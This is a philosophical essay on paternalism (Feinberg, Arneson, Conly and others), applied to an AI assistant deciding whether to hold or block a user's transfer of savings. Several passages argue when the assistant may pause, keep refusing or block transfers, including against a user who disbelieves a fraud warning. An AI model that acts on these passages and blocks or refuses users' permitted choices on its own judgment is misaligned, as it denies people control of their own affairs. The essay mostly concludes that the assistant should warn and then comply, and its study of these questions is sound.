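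Feinberg saw that raising the standard as the danger grows might look like a compromise with hard paternalism, but he denied that it was one, because the aim is still to protect people only from harm they have not chosen to risk. He also held that nobody may raise the standard because they think the person's goal isn't worth the danger. They may raise it if the person has overlooked a safer way of reaching the same goal, because the person then lacks relevant knowledge. If the person still prefers the dangerous way for its own sake after learning of the safer one, they must be allowed to take it.

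### The presumption of nonvoluntariness

A passer-by can't observe where a stranger falls on this scale, so Feinberg reasons from the kind of act to the state of the person doing it. People rarely walk onto unsafe bridges, and when they do, it is much more often by mistake than on purpose. A passer-by who knows only that a man is stepping onto such a bridge should infer that the man is making a mistake.

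Whether we can infer that someone stepping onto a condemned bridge doesn't know it is unsafe depends on how many such people don't know compared with how many do, not on how rare the act is. Suppose 40 people step onto condemned bridges in a year, and 38 of them don't know and 2 do. Someone who stops all 40 on the assumption that they don't know will be right 95 per cent of the time. If the figures were 20 and 20, the act would be just as rare, but the assumption would be right only half the time, which is no better than guessing.

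Since the inference can be wrong, it justifies only holding the man back temporarily, and he must be let go if he turns out to know the bridge is unsafe and still wants to cross. Feinberg thinks the inference can justify stopping someone even when the danger alone would not be grave enough to justify it. The inference is a reason to look more carefully at whether the man meets the standard of voluntariness, but it doesn't raise that standard.

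In Feinberg's harder example, a man he calls John Doe is about to chop off his own hand with an axe. A policeman may use force to stop him, because people who do this are rarely in their right minds. Feinberg then imagines an official tribunal that decides whether Doe may go ahead. Doe does not have to prove that he is of sound mind, since Feinberg thinks requiring this would be a "dubious compliment" to Doe's autonomy. Its members should look into the facts together and treat what Doe says as part of the evidence. The stronger the presumption that he is not of sound mind and the worse the harm, the more thorough they should be.

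Doe can persuade the tribunal by giving a reason. Feinberg says on page 126 that Doe may offer "even a bad reason, so long as it is a relevant reason" that makes his act more intelligible. Even a bad reason helps because the tribunal suspected that Doe was psychotic, and Feinberg thinks a psychotic man would have no such reason to give. Similarly, a man who says he is crossing the condemned bridge to win a £20 bet has given a poor reason, but it shows that he knows the bridge may fall and is weighing that against something he wants. If he says instead that the river will catch him and set him down gently on the other side, the suspicion gets stronger.

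Giving a poor reason isn't always enough to be released immediately, though. In another of Feinberg's cases, a skater heads for a part of the lake where a red flag warns of thin ice. He says that he understands the flag and wants to skate there "because it is so pretty". His reason is relevant and more or less intelligible, but Feinberg would still allow an onlooker to hold him back by force until independent tests show that he is merely foolish and eccentric. Feinberg seems to treat the reason as evidence that others must weigh against the danger, and it is too weak to settle the matter when the skater may drown within a minute.

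In all these cases, the people conducting the inquiry must ask whether the choice is really the person's own, not whether it is wise. If they could keep holding Doe because they found his reason unconvincing, they would release only people who agreed with them, and soft paternalism would in practice become hard paternalism. They may treat extreme unreasonableness as a sign that something is wrong, but then they have to look for what is wrong and let him go if they can't find it.

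Feinberg thinks few kinds of act support a clear presumption about how voluntary the choice is. Some are forms of self-injury that psychiatrists regard as probable symptoms of psychosis, such as self-blinding. Others are common-sense cases of error, like the bridge, the arsenic and swimming in badly polluted water. Suicide is in neither group, because people kill themselves for very different reasons, some reasonable and some not. Someone who knows only that a person intends to die is therefore probably not entitled to presume anything about how voluntary the choice is. Feinberg complains that lawyers and psychiatrists often assume the opposite. His example is a legal brief about Gary Gilmore, a convicted murderer in Utah who gave up his right to appeal his death sentence. The brief described this as choosing suicide and said that most psychiatrists regard the impulse to suicide as a form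 of mental illness.

Feinberg would nevertheless let others hold a suicidal person back while they find out more, because death is so grave and can't be undone. People may therefore hold someone back either because the act is usually done by mistake or while impaired, or because so much is at stake that they should check even if they have no idea what they will find.

### Dr. Doe and Mr. Roe

The argument so far depends on distinguishing a choice that rests on a mistake from one that is merely unwise. Feinberg draws this distinction through a series of short conversations. A patient, Mr. Roe, asks for a drug, and Dr. Doe refuses to prescribe it because it will harm Roe physically. Feinberg then gives Roe three different replies.

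Suppose Roe says that the doctor is wrong and that the drug is harmless. They disagree about a medical fact, and a layman who contradicts a doctor about such facts is very probably mistaken. Roe wants to swallow a harmless pill, and this one is harmful, so he hasn't chosen to take it. Feinberg thinks the law should back the doctor. He allows for exceptions, because calling something a "harm" can involve an unstated value judgment. Roe might be a mystic who regards physical health as a distraction and doesn't mind if his trances damage his liver. Feinberg would like such people to be able to apply to a special board for an exemption, if that isn't too cumbersome.

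Suppose instead that Roe replies, "That's just what I want." He has the facts right, but the answer is so odd that Doe may reasonably suspect some illness or severe depression. The suspicion needs other evidence, since it would be circular to infer that Roe is ill from his wish to harm himself, and then call the wish nonvoluntary because he is ill. If nobody finds any, and no spouse or child needs protecting, the state has to leave him alone.

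Lastly, Roe might say that he knows about the harm but doesn't care, because the pleasure will be worth it. Feinberg calls this the litmus test that separates the liberal from the paternalist. If the state stopped Roe, it would be claiming to know better than he does what his pleasures are worth. Feinberg would make an exception only if the choice were so bad that it cast doubt on Roe's sanity, as when the drug gives an hour of mild euphoria followed at once by an agonising death. Smoking doesn't raise that doubt. Feinberg thinks it unreasonable to smoke or to leave off a seat belt, but he accepts that thousands of perfectly rational people do both. He would have the state confront smokers constantly with the medical facts, and perhaps even use taxes to make smoking less attractive. Mill, who opposed taxing alcohol to discourage drinking, would not have supported the taxes.

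A list earlier in Feinberg's chapter helps to explain these verdicts. He says that to judge whether a risk is reasonable, one needs to know how likely the harm is, how serious it would be, how likely the person is to achieve their goal, how much the goal matters to them, and whether there is a safer way to achieve it. An outsider can often check all of these except how much the goal matters to the person, which is the *V* in the sum about Mill's bridge that the onlooker could not see. Roe is wrong about something Doe can check when he says that the drug is harmless, but he is reporting his own *V* when he says that the pleasure is worth it. Gerald Dworkin makes the same distinction in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy with two people about to jump from a window. One believes he will float gently to the ground, and the other thinks it important to be spontaneous. Someone who allows interference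 only with mistakes of fact may restrain the first man but not the second.

### Salt, arsenic and the man who won't believe it

In Feinberg's purest example of a mistake of fact, the victim could not have avoided the mistake. Somebody has switched the labels on the salt and the arsenic, and a man is about to season his eggs. He is voluntarily shaking the container and voluntarily putting what he takes to be salt on his food, but he is not voluntarily poisoning himself. Feinberg calls the first two descriptions of the act "thin" and the third, which includes the unexpected consequence, "thick". Anyone deciding whether to stop the man should go by the thick description, because it includes the poisoning.

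Arneson raised an objection in *Mill versus Paternalism*, where he defended Mill's ban on paternalism, though he later turned against it. People constantly misjudge how best to get what they want, and sometimes lose sight of what they most value. If every such error makes an act nonvoluntary, then no act that involves a mistake is safe from interference, and Mill clearly thought that people had a right to make their own mistakes. Arneson also distrusted the distinction between thick and thin descriptions. He argued that the man at breakfast is doing one thing, however we describe it, and that we need a single verdict on whether he is doing it voluntarily.

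Feinberg concedes the point for mistakes about values but not for mistakes of fact. If a man misjudges what matters most to him, and nobody has deceived or coerced him, the error is his own and he has a right to act on it. But Feinberg asks why anyone would want a right to eat arsenic in the belief that it is salt. He also thinks that Arneson's appeal to a single act counts against Arneson's own position. The only way to prevent the poisoning is to stop the man from shaking the container, so anyone who would save him has to interfere with something he is doing voluntarily under the thin description.

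Arneson and Feinberg disagree mainly about whether it matters that a mistake is the person's own fault. Arneson would allow the rescue at breakfast because the man had no way of knowing about the labels. For the same reason, he would allow someone to stop a walker at an unmarked bridge. But if the bridge had an "unsafe" sign that the walker could see, Arneson would not allow anyone to hold him back even briefly. Feinberg replies with the example of a walker who reads the sign, hears a policeman shout a warning, and answers that it's all a lie, perhaps a capitalist plot. This walker is stubborn and a little paranoid, but he isn't choosing to fall onto the rocks, because he thinks the bridge will hold. Feinberg would keep him off it, just as he would keep the arsenic from a diner who thinks the warning is a joke. He says that letting such people die would be an excessive punishment for stubbornness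 and an odd way to respect their autonomy.

This answer works well when the danger is beyond serious doubt. The walker and the policeman both want the walker to reach the other side, and one of them is wrong about whether he will. The answer gets weaker as the doubt grows, because the policeman may be the one who is wrong. Feinberg addresses this with the example of two inventors who want to fly off a tall building. One has strapped on iron wings wrapped in cloth, and people may stop him. The other, Dr. Brink, has spent ten years designing wings from a new plastic and arguing about them with other scientists, most of whom think he has misread his data. Nobody knows for certain what will happen, and Feinberg would let Brink jump. Feinberg would also let Mr. Roe have his drug if Roe were a distinguished biochemist whose own experiments had convinced him it was safe. When the facts are open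 to real scientific dispute, such a person has a right to "make his own mistake".

### Where Feinberg goes further than Mill

Mill let a passer-by use force against an ordinary adult only when the danger was certain and there was no time for a warning. Feinberg requires neither condition for stopping someone briefly to check whether they know what they are doing, and a fairly small chance of terrible harm may justify it. His soft paternalist may even support compulsory education about risks, such as a safety course for motorcyclists. But anyone who passes the check must be let go, however great the danger. Feinberg would therefore release a man who knew he was certain to fall, while Mill never said whether he would do the same.

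Feinberg also goes further than Mill with people who hear the warning and reject it. Mill expected a warning to let the man judge for himself. For Feinberg, a man who disbelieves a proven fact is still ignorant of it, even after a warning. But Feinberg wants something close to certain knowledge before anyone overrides a considered disbelief. So stopping a person to ask takes much less evidence than continuing to stop them after they have answered.

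### Feinberg on the savings case

In (A), the user doesn't know that the platform is on the fraud list. People hardly ever send their savings to a fraudster knowingly and do it much more often by mistake, so the presumption applies and the assistant may hold the money. The case is stronger because someone has probably lied to the user. Feinberg says we have a much stronger reason to presume that a person's choice is nonvoluntary when we know someone has deceived them about a relevant fact. The hold ends when the user has learned of the listing and decided what to do. Nearly everyone will cancel, but if someone replies that they know it's a fraud and are sending the money anyway, the assistant may look for signs of illness or pressure, and has to make the transfer if there are none.

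The user in (D) is like the walker who calls the warning a lie. They want a sound investment and believe that this is one. If the evidence of fraud is close to conclusive, Feinberg's view allows the assistant to keep refusing to release the money while the user remains mistaken. This goes beyond an ordinary hold, since the assistant has already concluded that the choice isn't voluntary enough. But regulators also list firms on suspicion, or for failing to register. If the listing shows only that the regulator has doubts, and the user has gone through the firm's audited accounts and can explain why the regulator is wrong, they are more like Dr. Brink and may act on their own judgment. Merely saying that regulators protect the big banks doesn't put the facts in dispute in the same way. If the listing is weak, though, the assistant lacks the near-certainty that Feinberg requires, so it would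 be hard to justify blocking even a user who says only this for long.

In (B), the investment is lawful and the user understands the risk. All the savings are at stake and the loss could be permanent, so the standard is high. The assistant may therefore pause to make sure the user has taken in the chance of losing everything, but the pause should be short because the user can already describe the risk accurately. The assistant may also mention a safer way of getting the same return, if there is one. After that it must let the transfer go through, even if the user's reason is as weak as Mr. Roe's pleasure.

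The user in (C) is drunk or manic, and both conditions are on Feinberg's list. Impairment alone is not enough, because he thinks even a drunkard's choice of a ham sandwich deserves respect. The assistant may hold the transfer because the user is impaired and could lose everything, and it should send the money if the user confirms the instruction when sober. Mania is a harder case, as it was for Mill. Feinberg says many people with a mental illness reason perfectly well, so neither a diagnosis nor the boldness of the investment is enough to show that the user can't currently weigh the risk. The assistant would need independent signs of that, and it may hold the transfer only as long as the user remains unable to weigh the risk.

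Feinberg describes a case close to (E), where a caller is hurrying the user. In July 1980 a stuntman named Steve Lewis was due to leap over two cars travelling at a hundred miles an hour for the American television programme *That's Incredible*. He lost his nerve and asked to postpone, but the director, who had a plane to catch, screamed at him to jump. He jumped, and surgeons later had to amputate his foot. Nobody forced him at gunpoint, but Feinberg thinks that shouting at a tired and frightened man can work like a series of shoves, and that when a person's own safety is at stake, even slight shoves may make the choice nonvoluntary enough for others to step in. Someone on the set could rightly have blocked the cameras and urged Lewis to think again.

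An assistant may do much the same by holding the transfer until the caller is off the line. It should check whether the deadline is real, because Feinberg warns against stopping people whose circumstances really do force them to act. A man whose cabin is surrounded by fire may have to ski out through burning trees, and anyone who detains him because his choice isn't free will kill him. In (E), the only evidence of a deadline is the word of the caller who is pressing the user. If Lewis had thought it over calmly and still decided to jump, the person in front of the cameras would have had to take his word for it and stand aside. If the user still wants to invest when an hour has passed since the call, the assistant must likewise take the user's word and allow the transfer, unless the platform turns out to be a fraud.

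## The view that informed choices may be stopped too

Feinberg would let the user in (B) put everything into a lawful, very risky investment, because the user understands the risk and has decided to take it. Hard paternalists think such a choice should sometimes be stopped, because harm to a person is still a reason to stop them after they have knowingly accepted it, and this reason sometimes outweighs their choice. They can agree that most adults do better when they run their own lives, and they don't claim that outsiders should generally overrule people.

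Arneson came to this view after defending something close to hard antipaternalism, "not very consistently or successfully", as he later put it. In his essay on Feinberg, he argues only that the principled objections to hard paternalism fail, and leaves open how often it is a good idea in practice.

### Slight intrusions and enormous losses

Arneson starts from the claim that, for any right, some infringements harm the victim much less than others. A thief who takes your spare shirt button infringes the same property right as one who empties your house, but you lose far less. This is true even of the right not to be killed. If a man is already falling from a tall building and someone in an office shoots him for target practice, the bullet shortens his life by only a couple of seconds.

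The right against paternalism varies in the same way. A seat-belt law interferes with a person's control over her own life, but far less than a religious government that dictates nearly every important choice. Paternalists act for the sake of the person they interfere with, so they always weigh her right against her own good. When the intrusion is tiny and the good is enormous, as may happen, Arneson calls it "fanaticism" to insist on the right.

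Feinberg replies that a person's sovereignty can give way to other people's rights but never to his own good. *Autonomy, Sovereignty, and Privacy* (Feinberg, 1983), a lecture he later worked into *Harm to Self*, draws an analogy with nations, whose sovereignty may be weighed only against another nation's sovereignty, as in self-defence.

Feinberg's comparison with nations mostly restates the disagreement. If sovereignty is all or nothing, a slight intrusion is still an intrusion, but it doesn't follow that intruding is always wrong. Arneson borrows a distinction from the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, who says that we infringe a right when we do what it forbids, but violate it only when doing so is wrong. Feinberg needs to show that every paternalistic infringement is a violation, and the comparison doesn't show that.

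Feinberg also weakens his own case by allowing taxes that discourage smoking. Arneson asks why harm to oneself should count as a reason in tax policy but not in criminal law. Feinberg replies that criminal penalties differ in kind from a tax because they involve condemnation and much heavier coercion. This reply is little help with an AI assistant, which can't impose criminal penalties. Anyone who wants to forbid an assistant to interfere with informed choices has to rely on personal sovereignty itself, which Arneson takes to bind private individuals as well as legislators.

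### Hikers in the hunting season

Many people would accept a law that made walkers wear bright red in the woods during hunting season. Feinberg tries to defend such a law without hard paternalism. Some walkers would put on deer-coloured clothes without thinking about the danger, so their choice would not be voluntary enough, and the law would restrict the others only as a side effect. Shootings would also affect other people, since public hospitals would have to treat the wounded and hunters who shot someone by accident would suffer.

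Arneson removes these reasons one at a time. He supposes that everybody knows about the danger, so no one goes out in drab clothing by mistake. He also supposes that people who refuse to wear red must buy insurance that covers the cost of their injuries, and that the hunters are careful, conservative people who have no sympathy for these hikers and would feel no guilt about hitting one. The law then protects only some young adults who enjoy flamboyant risks. Arneson still finds the law obviously sensible, and he concludes that the hikers' own safety was the main reason for it all along.

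The example is persuasive because the law only requires the hikers to wear red jackets and lets them go wherever they like. But Arneson has also supposed that they go out for the thrill of the danger, so the red jacket takes away part of what they came for. Ten made much the same complaint about people who call seat belts a trivial imposition. In terms of the sum about Mill's bridge, Arneson has to set *V*, the value of the risky walk, very low, although the hikers seem to set it high.

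Arneson is willing to stop people from acting on informed choices. Feinberg thinks that a person's good depends largely on their basic desires, so if someone wants above all to count the blades of grass on courthouse lawns, counting them is good for that person. Arneson thinks some aims are more worthwhile than others and that people can be wrong about which ones are. If he is right, an informed choice may take someone away from a good life, and "a hard coercive shove" may move them back toward one.

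Arneson's most extreme example is Tom, the "Pouting Young Adult", who wants to die over a disappointment that may be as small as someone else adopting the rabbit he wanted. Tom is not ill or deceived, and he knows that he would get over it. Feinberg's principles protect Tom's choice as long as it is voluntary enough, but Arneson can't accept this. He thinks people have a duty to make something worthwhile of their lives, for themselves or for others, and that Tom may not end his life for a frivolous reason. He would still permit suicide for a dying patient in severe pain that no drug can relieve.

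Few real people are like Tom, and Feinberg would let others restrain him while they checked for depression or confusion. But Arneson stipulates that Tom has neither, and he credits Feinberg with admitting that a choice like Tom's could be voluntary. Most people will probably feel that Feinberg's view gives the wrong answer here. The example is less relevant to choices about money, because Arneson would consider coercion only when someone is failing egregiously to make anything of their life, and a person who loses their savings can still live a thoroughly worthwhile life.

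### People who choose badly

Arneson describes voluntary choice as a tool that works some of the time and should sometimes be put aside. He says a lucky person can have a wonderful life without deciding anything carefully, while an unlucky person can make a series of informed, deliberate decisions that all end in disaster. Feinberg, who puts a person's right to choose before their good, would reject this description, so the argument will mainly convince readers who already value choice for its results.

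Arneson's argument from fairness is harder to dismiss. People differ, through no fault of their own, in how well they choose. Someone who always chose well would gain almost nothing from a paternalistic rule, except perhaps the time saved by not considering bad options. Bad choosers can gain a lot, and on average they are already worse off. Many philosophers think a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who would otherwise be badly off, and anyone who agrees has a reason to favour rules that help bad choosers.

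Some invented figures show how this could change the verdict on a rule. Suppose a rule against putting all one's savings into a single risky investment costs ten good choosers £2,000 each in lost profits and saves ten bad choosers £1,500 each. The rule costs £20,000 in total and saves £15,000, so it isn't worth having if every pound counts equally. But if a pound counts one and a half times when it goes to a bad chooser, the savings are worth £22,500 and the rule is worth having. Arneson, who admits he is putting the point aggressively, says antipaternalism looks like "an ideology of the good choosers".

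A law usually has to treat good and bad choosers alike, but an assistant deals with one user at a time. If it could tell good choosers from bad, it could protect the bad ones without burdening the good ones. It would then be acting on a low opinion of a particular user's judgment, which many people would find insulting. The philosopher Jason Hanna, who defends paternalism in *In Our Best Interest* (2018), thinks critics make too much of the insult. According to Cohen's review, Hanna points out that we can respect someone's ability to form their own idea of a good life and still doubt that they will reliably act prudently. University teachers do this when they make adult students hand in drafts of their papers. That seems right, although students have at least signed up to be taught.

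### Conly's case against autonomy

Other hard paternalists think nearly everyone chooses badly. In *Against Autonomy*, Conly (2013) draws on psychology and behavioural economics to argue that people reason too poorly for their autonomy to be worth the harm it does them. She would ban cigarettes and trans fats, make restaurants serve smaller portions, increase the amount people must save and control how much debt they can take on. She thinks people's mistakes keep them from reaching their own goals and that the law should help them do so. Unlike Arneson, she therefore doesn't need to say that people want the wrong things.

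Conly imagines that the person next to you is about to drink antifreeze, mistaking it for a sports drink of the same colour. You tell him what it is, but he doesn't believe you. Conly would grab his arm. Feinberg would too, just as he would stop a man about to put arsenic on his eggs. So far, a soft paternalist has no reason to object.

They disagree about people who have heard the facts and accept them. When Conly wrote, about 20 per cent of American adults smoked, and she thought most of them probably wished they didn't. Many motorcyclists who ride without a helmet know they are more likely to suffer a grave injury, but may never have vividly imagined living with one. They "sort of know" the risk, and Conly thinks most of us live that way most of the time. She finds no neutral way to decide whether such people count as informed, and concludes that there is no natural boundary between soft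 and hard paternalism. Her test is whether an interference does more good than harm, counting the psychological burden on the person as well as the costs to society.

The line between informed and uninformed choices can be blurred and still separate very different cases. An investor who can state the chance of losing everything is in a very different position from a man who mistakes antifreeze for a sports drink, even though there may be many people in between who only partly know what they are risking. Feinberg compared another rough distinction, between choices that mainly affect the chooser and those that affect others, to the one between night and day, which have twilight between them.

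It can also be hard to tell a mistake from an unusual preference. In a passage from *Escaping Paternalism* that Econlib quotes, the economists Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman say that what looks like irrational optimism may reflect unusual preferences, or a positive outlook that helps someone succeed in life overall despite the extra risk. For example, an entrepreneur who overrates her chances on one deal may have built her career on the same optimism.

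Even if Conly is right about all this, she is arguing for laws passed by an elected government. She rejects private individuals interfering in one another's lives, which she thinks would be chaotic and inefficient. She adds that everyone shares these weaknesses, so they give no group a right to rule over the rest. A company that trained its assistant to stop its users' investments would come rather close to ruling over its users in this way, unless a legislature had told it to do so.

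### Ignorance that people bring on themselves

Hanna has a different objection to soft paternalism, about people who are to blame for their own ignorance. Suppose a user opens the risk statement for an investment, sees that it is forty pages long, and sends the money without reading it. A soft paternalist has to decide whether this kind of ignorance voids the choice.

If it does, others may interfere with a great many people who freely decided not to look into something. Hanna, quoted in Taylor's *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance* (2024), objects that nobody could then even choose to stay uninformed. If it doesn't, others must let a careless person come to ruin or death even when they could easily stop him. Soft paternalists don't want to accept either answer.

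Feinberg's iceboat example suggests an answer. A sailor who knows he has no idea how thick the ice is has accepted the risk that it is thin, unlike someone who carelessly assumes it is solid. The user who skipped the forty pages presumably knew they described some risks, so the assistant should usually allow the transfer.

Hanna also objects to this kind of answer by pointing out that a well-informed gambler who loses his money chose only to risk it. If we respect his choice because he chose the risk, we should also respect the choice of someone who knowingly took the risk of not reading the statement. If others may instead stop the second person because he didn't choose the loss, they may stop the gambler for the same reason. Hanna concludes that ignorance is irrelevant in itself. If others may stop an ill-informed choice, they may also stop a similar informed one, provided that stopping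 it would do as much good.

That condition will often fail. People who know the odds and still go ahead give some evidence that the prize matters a great deal to them, while many uninformed people would have backed out if they had known. So stopping the informed person will usually do less good. Soft paternalists might also base their distinction on consent. Taylor argues that ignorance and false beliefs can undermine a person's consent without undermining their autonomy, and someone who agrees to a small risk has not agreed to a large one.

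Compulsory lessons raise a similar problem. Feinberg would not make motorcyclists wear helmets, but he would let the state make them take a safety course first. Cohen reports Hanna's objection that if a rider's interests are a good enough reason to send her on the course against her wishes, nothing is especially objectionable about paternalism. If they are not, on Hanna's view, the course is itself hard paternalism, because it takes away her freedom to decide the conditions under which she makes her choices.

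Feinberg could answer that the course has the same purpose as a hold, which is to make sure riders know the dangers. This is reasonable when nobody can tell which riders already know them. But it gives him no reason to detain a rider who can pass a test on the first morning. It is also hard to see how he could require the course for a rider who truthfully says she knows she is missing something and doesn't want to hear it. The same goes for an assistant that makes users read a notice before a large transfer. If a user replies that they know what sort of thing the notice contains and would rather not read it, a consistent soft paternalist should probably let them skip it.

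### A small difference that changes everything

For Feinberg, when a choice is voluntary, the person's own good doesn't count at all as a reason to interfere, rather than counting but being outweighed by their liberty. Grill (2010), in *Anti-paternalism and Invalidation of Reasons*, calls this invalidation and argues that it has strange results. In his example, a person is trying to kill herself and others could stop her. Her liberty is a strong reason to leave her alone, but her life is a much stronger reason to stop her.

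Grill gives no numbers, but suppose her liberty counts for 10, her life counts for 100, and a choice is voluntary enough once it scores 70 out of 100. At a score of 69, both reasons count, and the case for stopping her is stronger by 90. At 70, her life no longer counts as a reason to stop her, so the case against stopping her is stronger by 10. One more scrap of information might move her from 69 to 70.

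Grill accepts that some thresholds are harmless. For example, we cross a bridge that is just safe enough and take a long detour around one that falls just short. But we don't have to draw a line between choices that are voluntary enough and choices that are not, unless we already accept a theory like Feinberg's. Grill thinks making the line vague doesn't help much, since that either hides the abrupt change or leaves some cases with no answer.

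He suggests a better repair, which is to let the person's good count for less as the choice becomes more voluntary. In the example, her life might count for 31 at a score of 69, 30 at 70, and nothing at 100. This removes the jump, and others may stop her until she reaches 90. But it also gives the hard paternalist most of what he wants. If 1,000 were at stake instead of 100, others could stop her until she reached 99, and hardly any choice is that voluntary.

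Another of Grill's cases doesn't depend on a threshold. Someone is about to perform a stunt, fully informed and entirely voluntarily, that endangers her and, to a small extent, a passer-by. If her liberty counts for 10, the danger to the passer-by for 8 and the danger to herself for 3, the two dangers together outweigh her liberty by 11 to 10. Feinberg has to leave out the 3 and allow the stunt, even though she may agree that her own safety counts for exactly 3 and disagree only about the passer-by. Ignoring a reason that everyone involved accepts, including her, does seem odd. But this problem arises only when somebody else is also in danger, and nobody else is in the savings case.

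### The freedom to fail

Cohen thinks that a reasonable person can object to paternalism even when it would make her better off. Following the philosopher William Glod, he describes a woman who wants to make her own choices and bear the consequences. She doesn't want to fail, but she would rather be free to fail than have someone else make failure impossible. Similarly, a smoker may hope not to die of cancer, and may even want to quit, but still prefer to be free to smoke.

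Arneson, a hard paternalist, regards autonomy as a key part of a good life, so he could give the woman's preference a good deal of weight and still stop her when the loss would be large enough. But Cohen's point is that she believes benefits she hasn't agreed to should not count at all as reasons for others to interfere with her, so she isn't asking anyone to weigh her preference against them. If people may treat one another only in ways that each can reasonably accept, others may plead with her but may not force her.

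This defends sovereignty better than the comparison with nations did, because it explains why someone might refuse to have her freedom weighed against her own good. But Cohen admits that it may also count against compulsory retirement saving and prescription-only medicines, at least when people defend them on paternalistic grounds, and he suggests that many soft paternalists have been inconsistent. It also applies only to people who share the woman's outlook. Others might welcome some interference, and an assistant can ask for their consent beforehand.

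### An informed gamble with all one's savings

In principle, hard paternalism allows an assistant to stop the transfer in (B), but Arneson's argument is strongest when the intrusion is slight and the loss enormous. Blocking the transfer is more than a slight intrusion because the user would not get the investment at all, whereas a driver wearing a seat belt still gets where she was going and a hiker in a red jacket still gets his walk. Sending most of the money and keeping back a few months' rent would be more like requiring a seat belt. The loss would be serious and perhaps permanent, though some people can bear to lose their savings.

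The assistant can't tell which kind of person this user is without knowing what else they have to live on, such as a pension, a salary or a house, and what they want the money for. Suppose the user has £40,000, and the investment has a 60 per cent chance of losing all of it and a 40 per cent chance of tripling it. The average outcome is £48,000, so the gamble looks favourable on paper, but it is a terrible idea for a 64-year-old with no other income. A mechanic who needs £110,000 by spring to buy the garage where she works may have no other way to get the money, and she may want the garage far more than £40,000 in the bank. The assistant could see her balance from her account, but not how much she wants the garage.

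The assistant would also need to know how much the user minds having someone else decide, and what the user would do after a refusal. If they made the transfer through the bank's app and never consulted the assistant again, the refusal would not have stopped the transfer, and they would miss any later warnings. Under Conly's test, that would count against interfering.

The assistant could find out most of this only by asking. If the user had forgotten a tax bill due in January, the assistant could remind them, and they might change their mind. If they had forgotten nothing and still wanted to invest, the assistant could justify blocking the payment only if it knew better than the user what the chance of success was worth to them. It is very unlikely to know that about the mechanic. So even if hard paternalism is true, the assistant in (B) should normally argue its case and then send the money.

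## The view that even soft paternalism goes too far

Arneson and Conly think Feinberg leaves people too free to harm themselves, but other critics think he is too ready to stop them. He would use force on a man who has merely made a mistake or is acting in a hurry, and these critics doubt that such a man has lost the right to decide for himself.

Hard antipaternalists hold that nobody may stop a competent, uncoerced adult from making a self-regarding choice, even an ill-informed or hasty one. Arneson complains that Feinberg never treated this view as a serious rival, although Feinberg describes several forms of it in *Harm to Self*. One form protects some choices that everybody knows are involuntary, and a stricter one forbids even briefly stopping someone to find out how voluntary their choice is. Other forms reject compulsory lessons about risk or set a lower standard of voluntariness than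 Feinberg's.

If there is no time to warn the man at the bridge, the strict form requires the passer-by to let him walk on and fall. But a hard antipaternalist who objects only to restraining people after a warning would allow the passer-by to grab him, explain the danger and release him.

### A nation's right to its delusions

Feinberg compared a person's control over his own life to a country's control over its territory, and Arneson uses the comparison against him. A sovereign country may base its policies on "dreams and delusions". If the United States sent troops into Mexico to stop the Mexican government from adopting policies based on demonstrably false theories, it would violate Mexico's sovereignty. Nobody thinks a country's sovereignty depends on whether its decisions are voluntary enough, so it is unclear why a person's should. Arneson wants to show that soft paternalists, who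 like to appeal to sovereignty, defend only "personal sovereignty lite". He isn't defending hard antipaternalism here.

Some of Feinberg's own remarks about competence make his position harder to defend. He thinks everyone above a minimum level of ability has an equal right to govern himself, regardless of any further intelligence or judgment. Someone just above that level may run his life badly and still keep his independence, "like a badly governed nation". Feinberg even says that only competent people, not jellyfish or newborn babies, can make stupid choices. A hard antipaternalist can reasonably ask why a man who has qualified to govern his whole life must qualify again before crossing an unsafe bridge.

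The difference Feinberg notes between persons and nations doesn't help him here. Another state may intervene to save a nation's people from extermination because they have rights, whereas a person's organs and desires have none. A person's sovereignty is therefore stronger than a nation's, and harder to reconcile with seizing anyone.

A better reply is that the Mexican government in the example has probably heard the objections to its theories, at least from its own opposition, and rejected them. It is like Feinberg's walker who hears the policeman's warning and calls it a capitalist plot. The man who knows nothing about the bridge is more like the captain of a ferry heading for a mine that isn't on his country's charts. Hardly any government would protest if a foreign patrol boat entered its waters without permission and blocked the ferry until the captain answered his radio. Governments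 also have reasons to keep their troops at home that don't apply to a passer-by. Invasions kill people, and a government that invades a neighbour for the neighbour's good often wants something for itself. So the comparison is a weak objection to a brief seizure, but a more serious one to Feinberg's view that others may go on restraining a man who has heard the warning and doesn't believe it.

### People who mean to be impulsive

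Arneson's driver, who is proud of acting on impulse, also lends some support to hard antipaternalism. Feinberg quotes a similar example from Arneson's earlier article on Mill. Heathcliff, in *Wuthering Heights*, would probably reason much better if therapists forcibly cured him of his self-destructive passion for Catherine, but forcing the cure on him would be wrong. Feinberg agrees, and he would protect a reckless way of life even if the person never deliberately chose it. He therefore already concedes most of what a hard antipaternalist could ask for on impulsiveness.

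Ignorance is a harder case. Suppose a man takes pride in never reading signs and walks past the one at the bridge. He may still approve of the habit even as he falls, but he doesn't know that this bridge is unsafe. Most strangers who walk past such a sign have missed it, so a passer-by who doesn't know about his pride is right to grab him first and then tell him that the planks are rotten. The man can disregard the warning if he likes, having lost a few seconds and the pleasure of not being told. An assistant would have less excuse than the passer-by for stepping in if its user had already said that they didn't want warnings.

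*The Duty Against Paternalism* goes further than hard antipaternalism. It argues that liberals have been wrong to make autonomy their ideal and should care about freedom instead. Only rational creatures can be autonomous, but animals, children and mentally incompetent people can all be free. Even a defective choice therefore deserves protection, and others may intervene only with the person's consent. Taken strictly, this view would forbid stopping even a delirious man at the bridge without his consent, which few people will accept.

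The argument is correct that a man being held is not free to walk on, whether or not his choice was truly his own, and soft paternalists tend to overlook this. They should admit it and say that a few seconds of freedom matter much less than the man's life. Feinberg can say so without giving up his main principle, because he refuses to weigh a person's good against their choice when the choice is voluntary enough, but not otherwise.

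### Seamus and the raccoons

Soft paternalists usually assume that ignorance makes a choice less autonomous. In his 2024 article on informed consent, Taylor argues that it doesn't. He first sets out the case for the usual view, drawing partly on the philosopher Sarah Buss. If someone does one thing only because they wrongly believe that it isn't a way of doing another, then in a sense they never authorised the second. The man at the bridge has authorised himself to walk across it, but not to fall off it.

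Taylor replies with the story of Seamus, who grew up in Scotland and knew raccoons only from Disney cartoons. He thought they were three to five inches long. When he met some ordinary ones in America, he took them for monsters and called the police. He would not have called if he had known they were a normal size, so on the usual view his mistake reduced his autonomy.

But autonomy means directing oneself, so whether Seamus directed himself to pick up the phone must depend on facts about Seamus. Whether his belief was false depends on how big raccoons are. If a false belief reduces autonomy, then another man with exactly the same thoughts, who had met raccoons that really were monstrous, would have been more self-directed than Seamus. Taylor thinks facts about raccoons can't settle how self-directed a person is.

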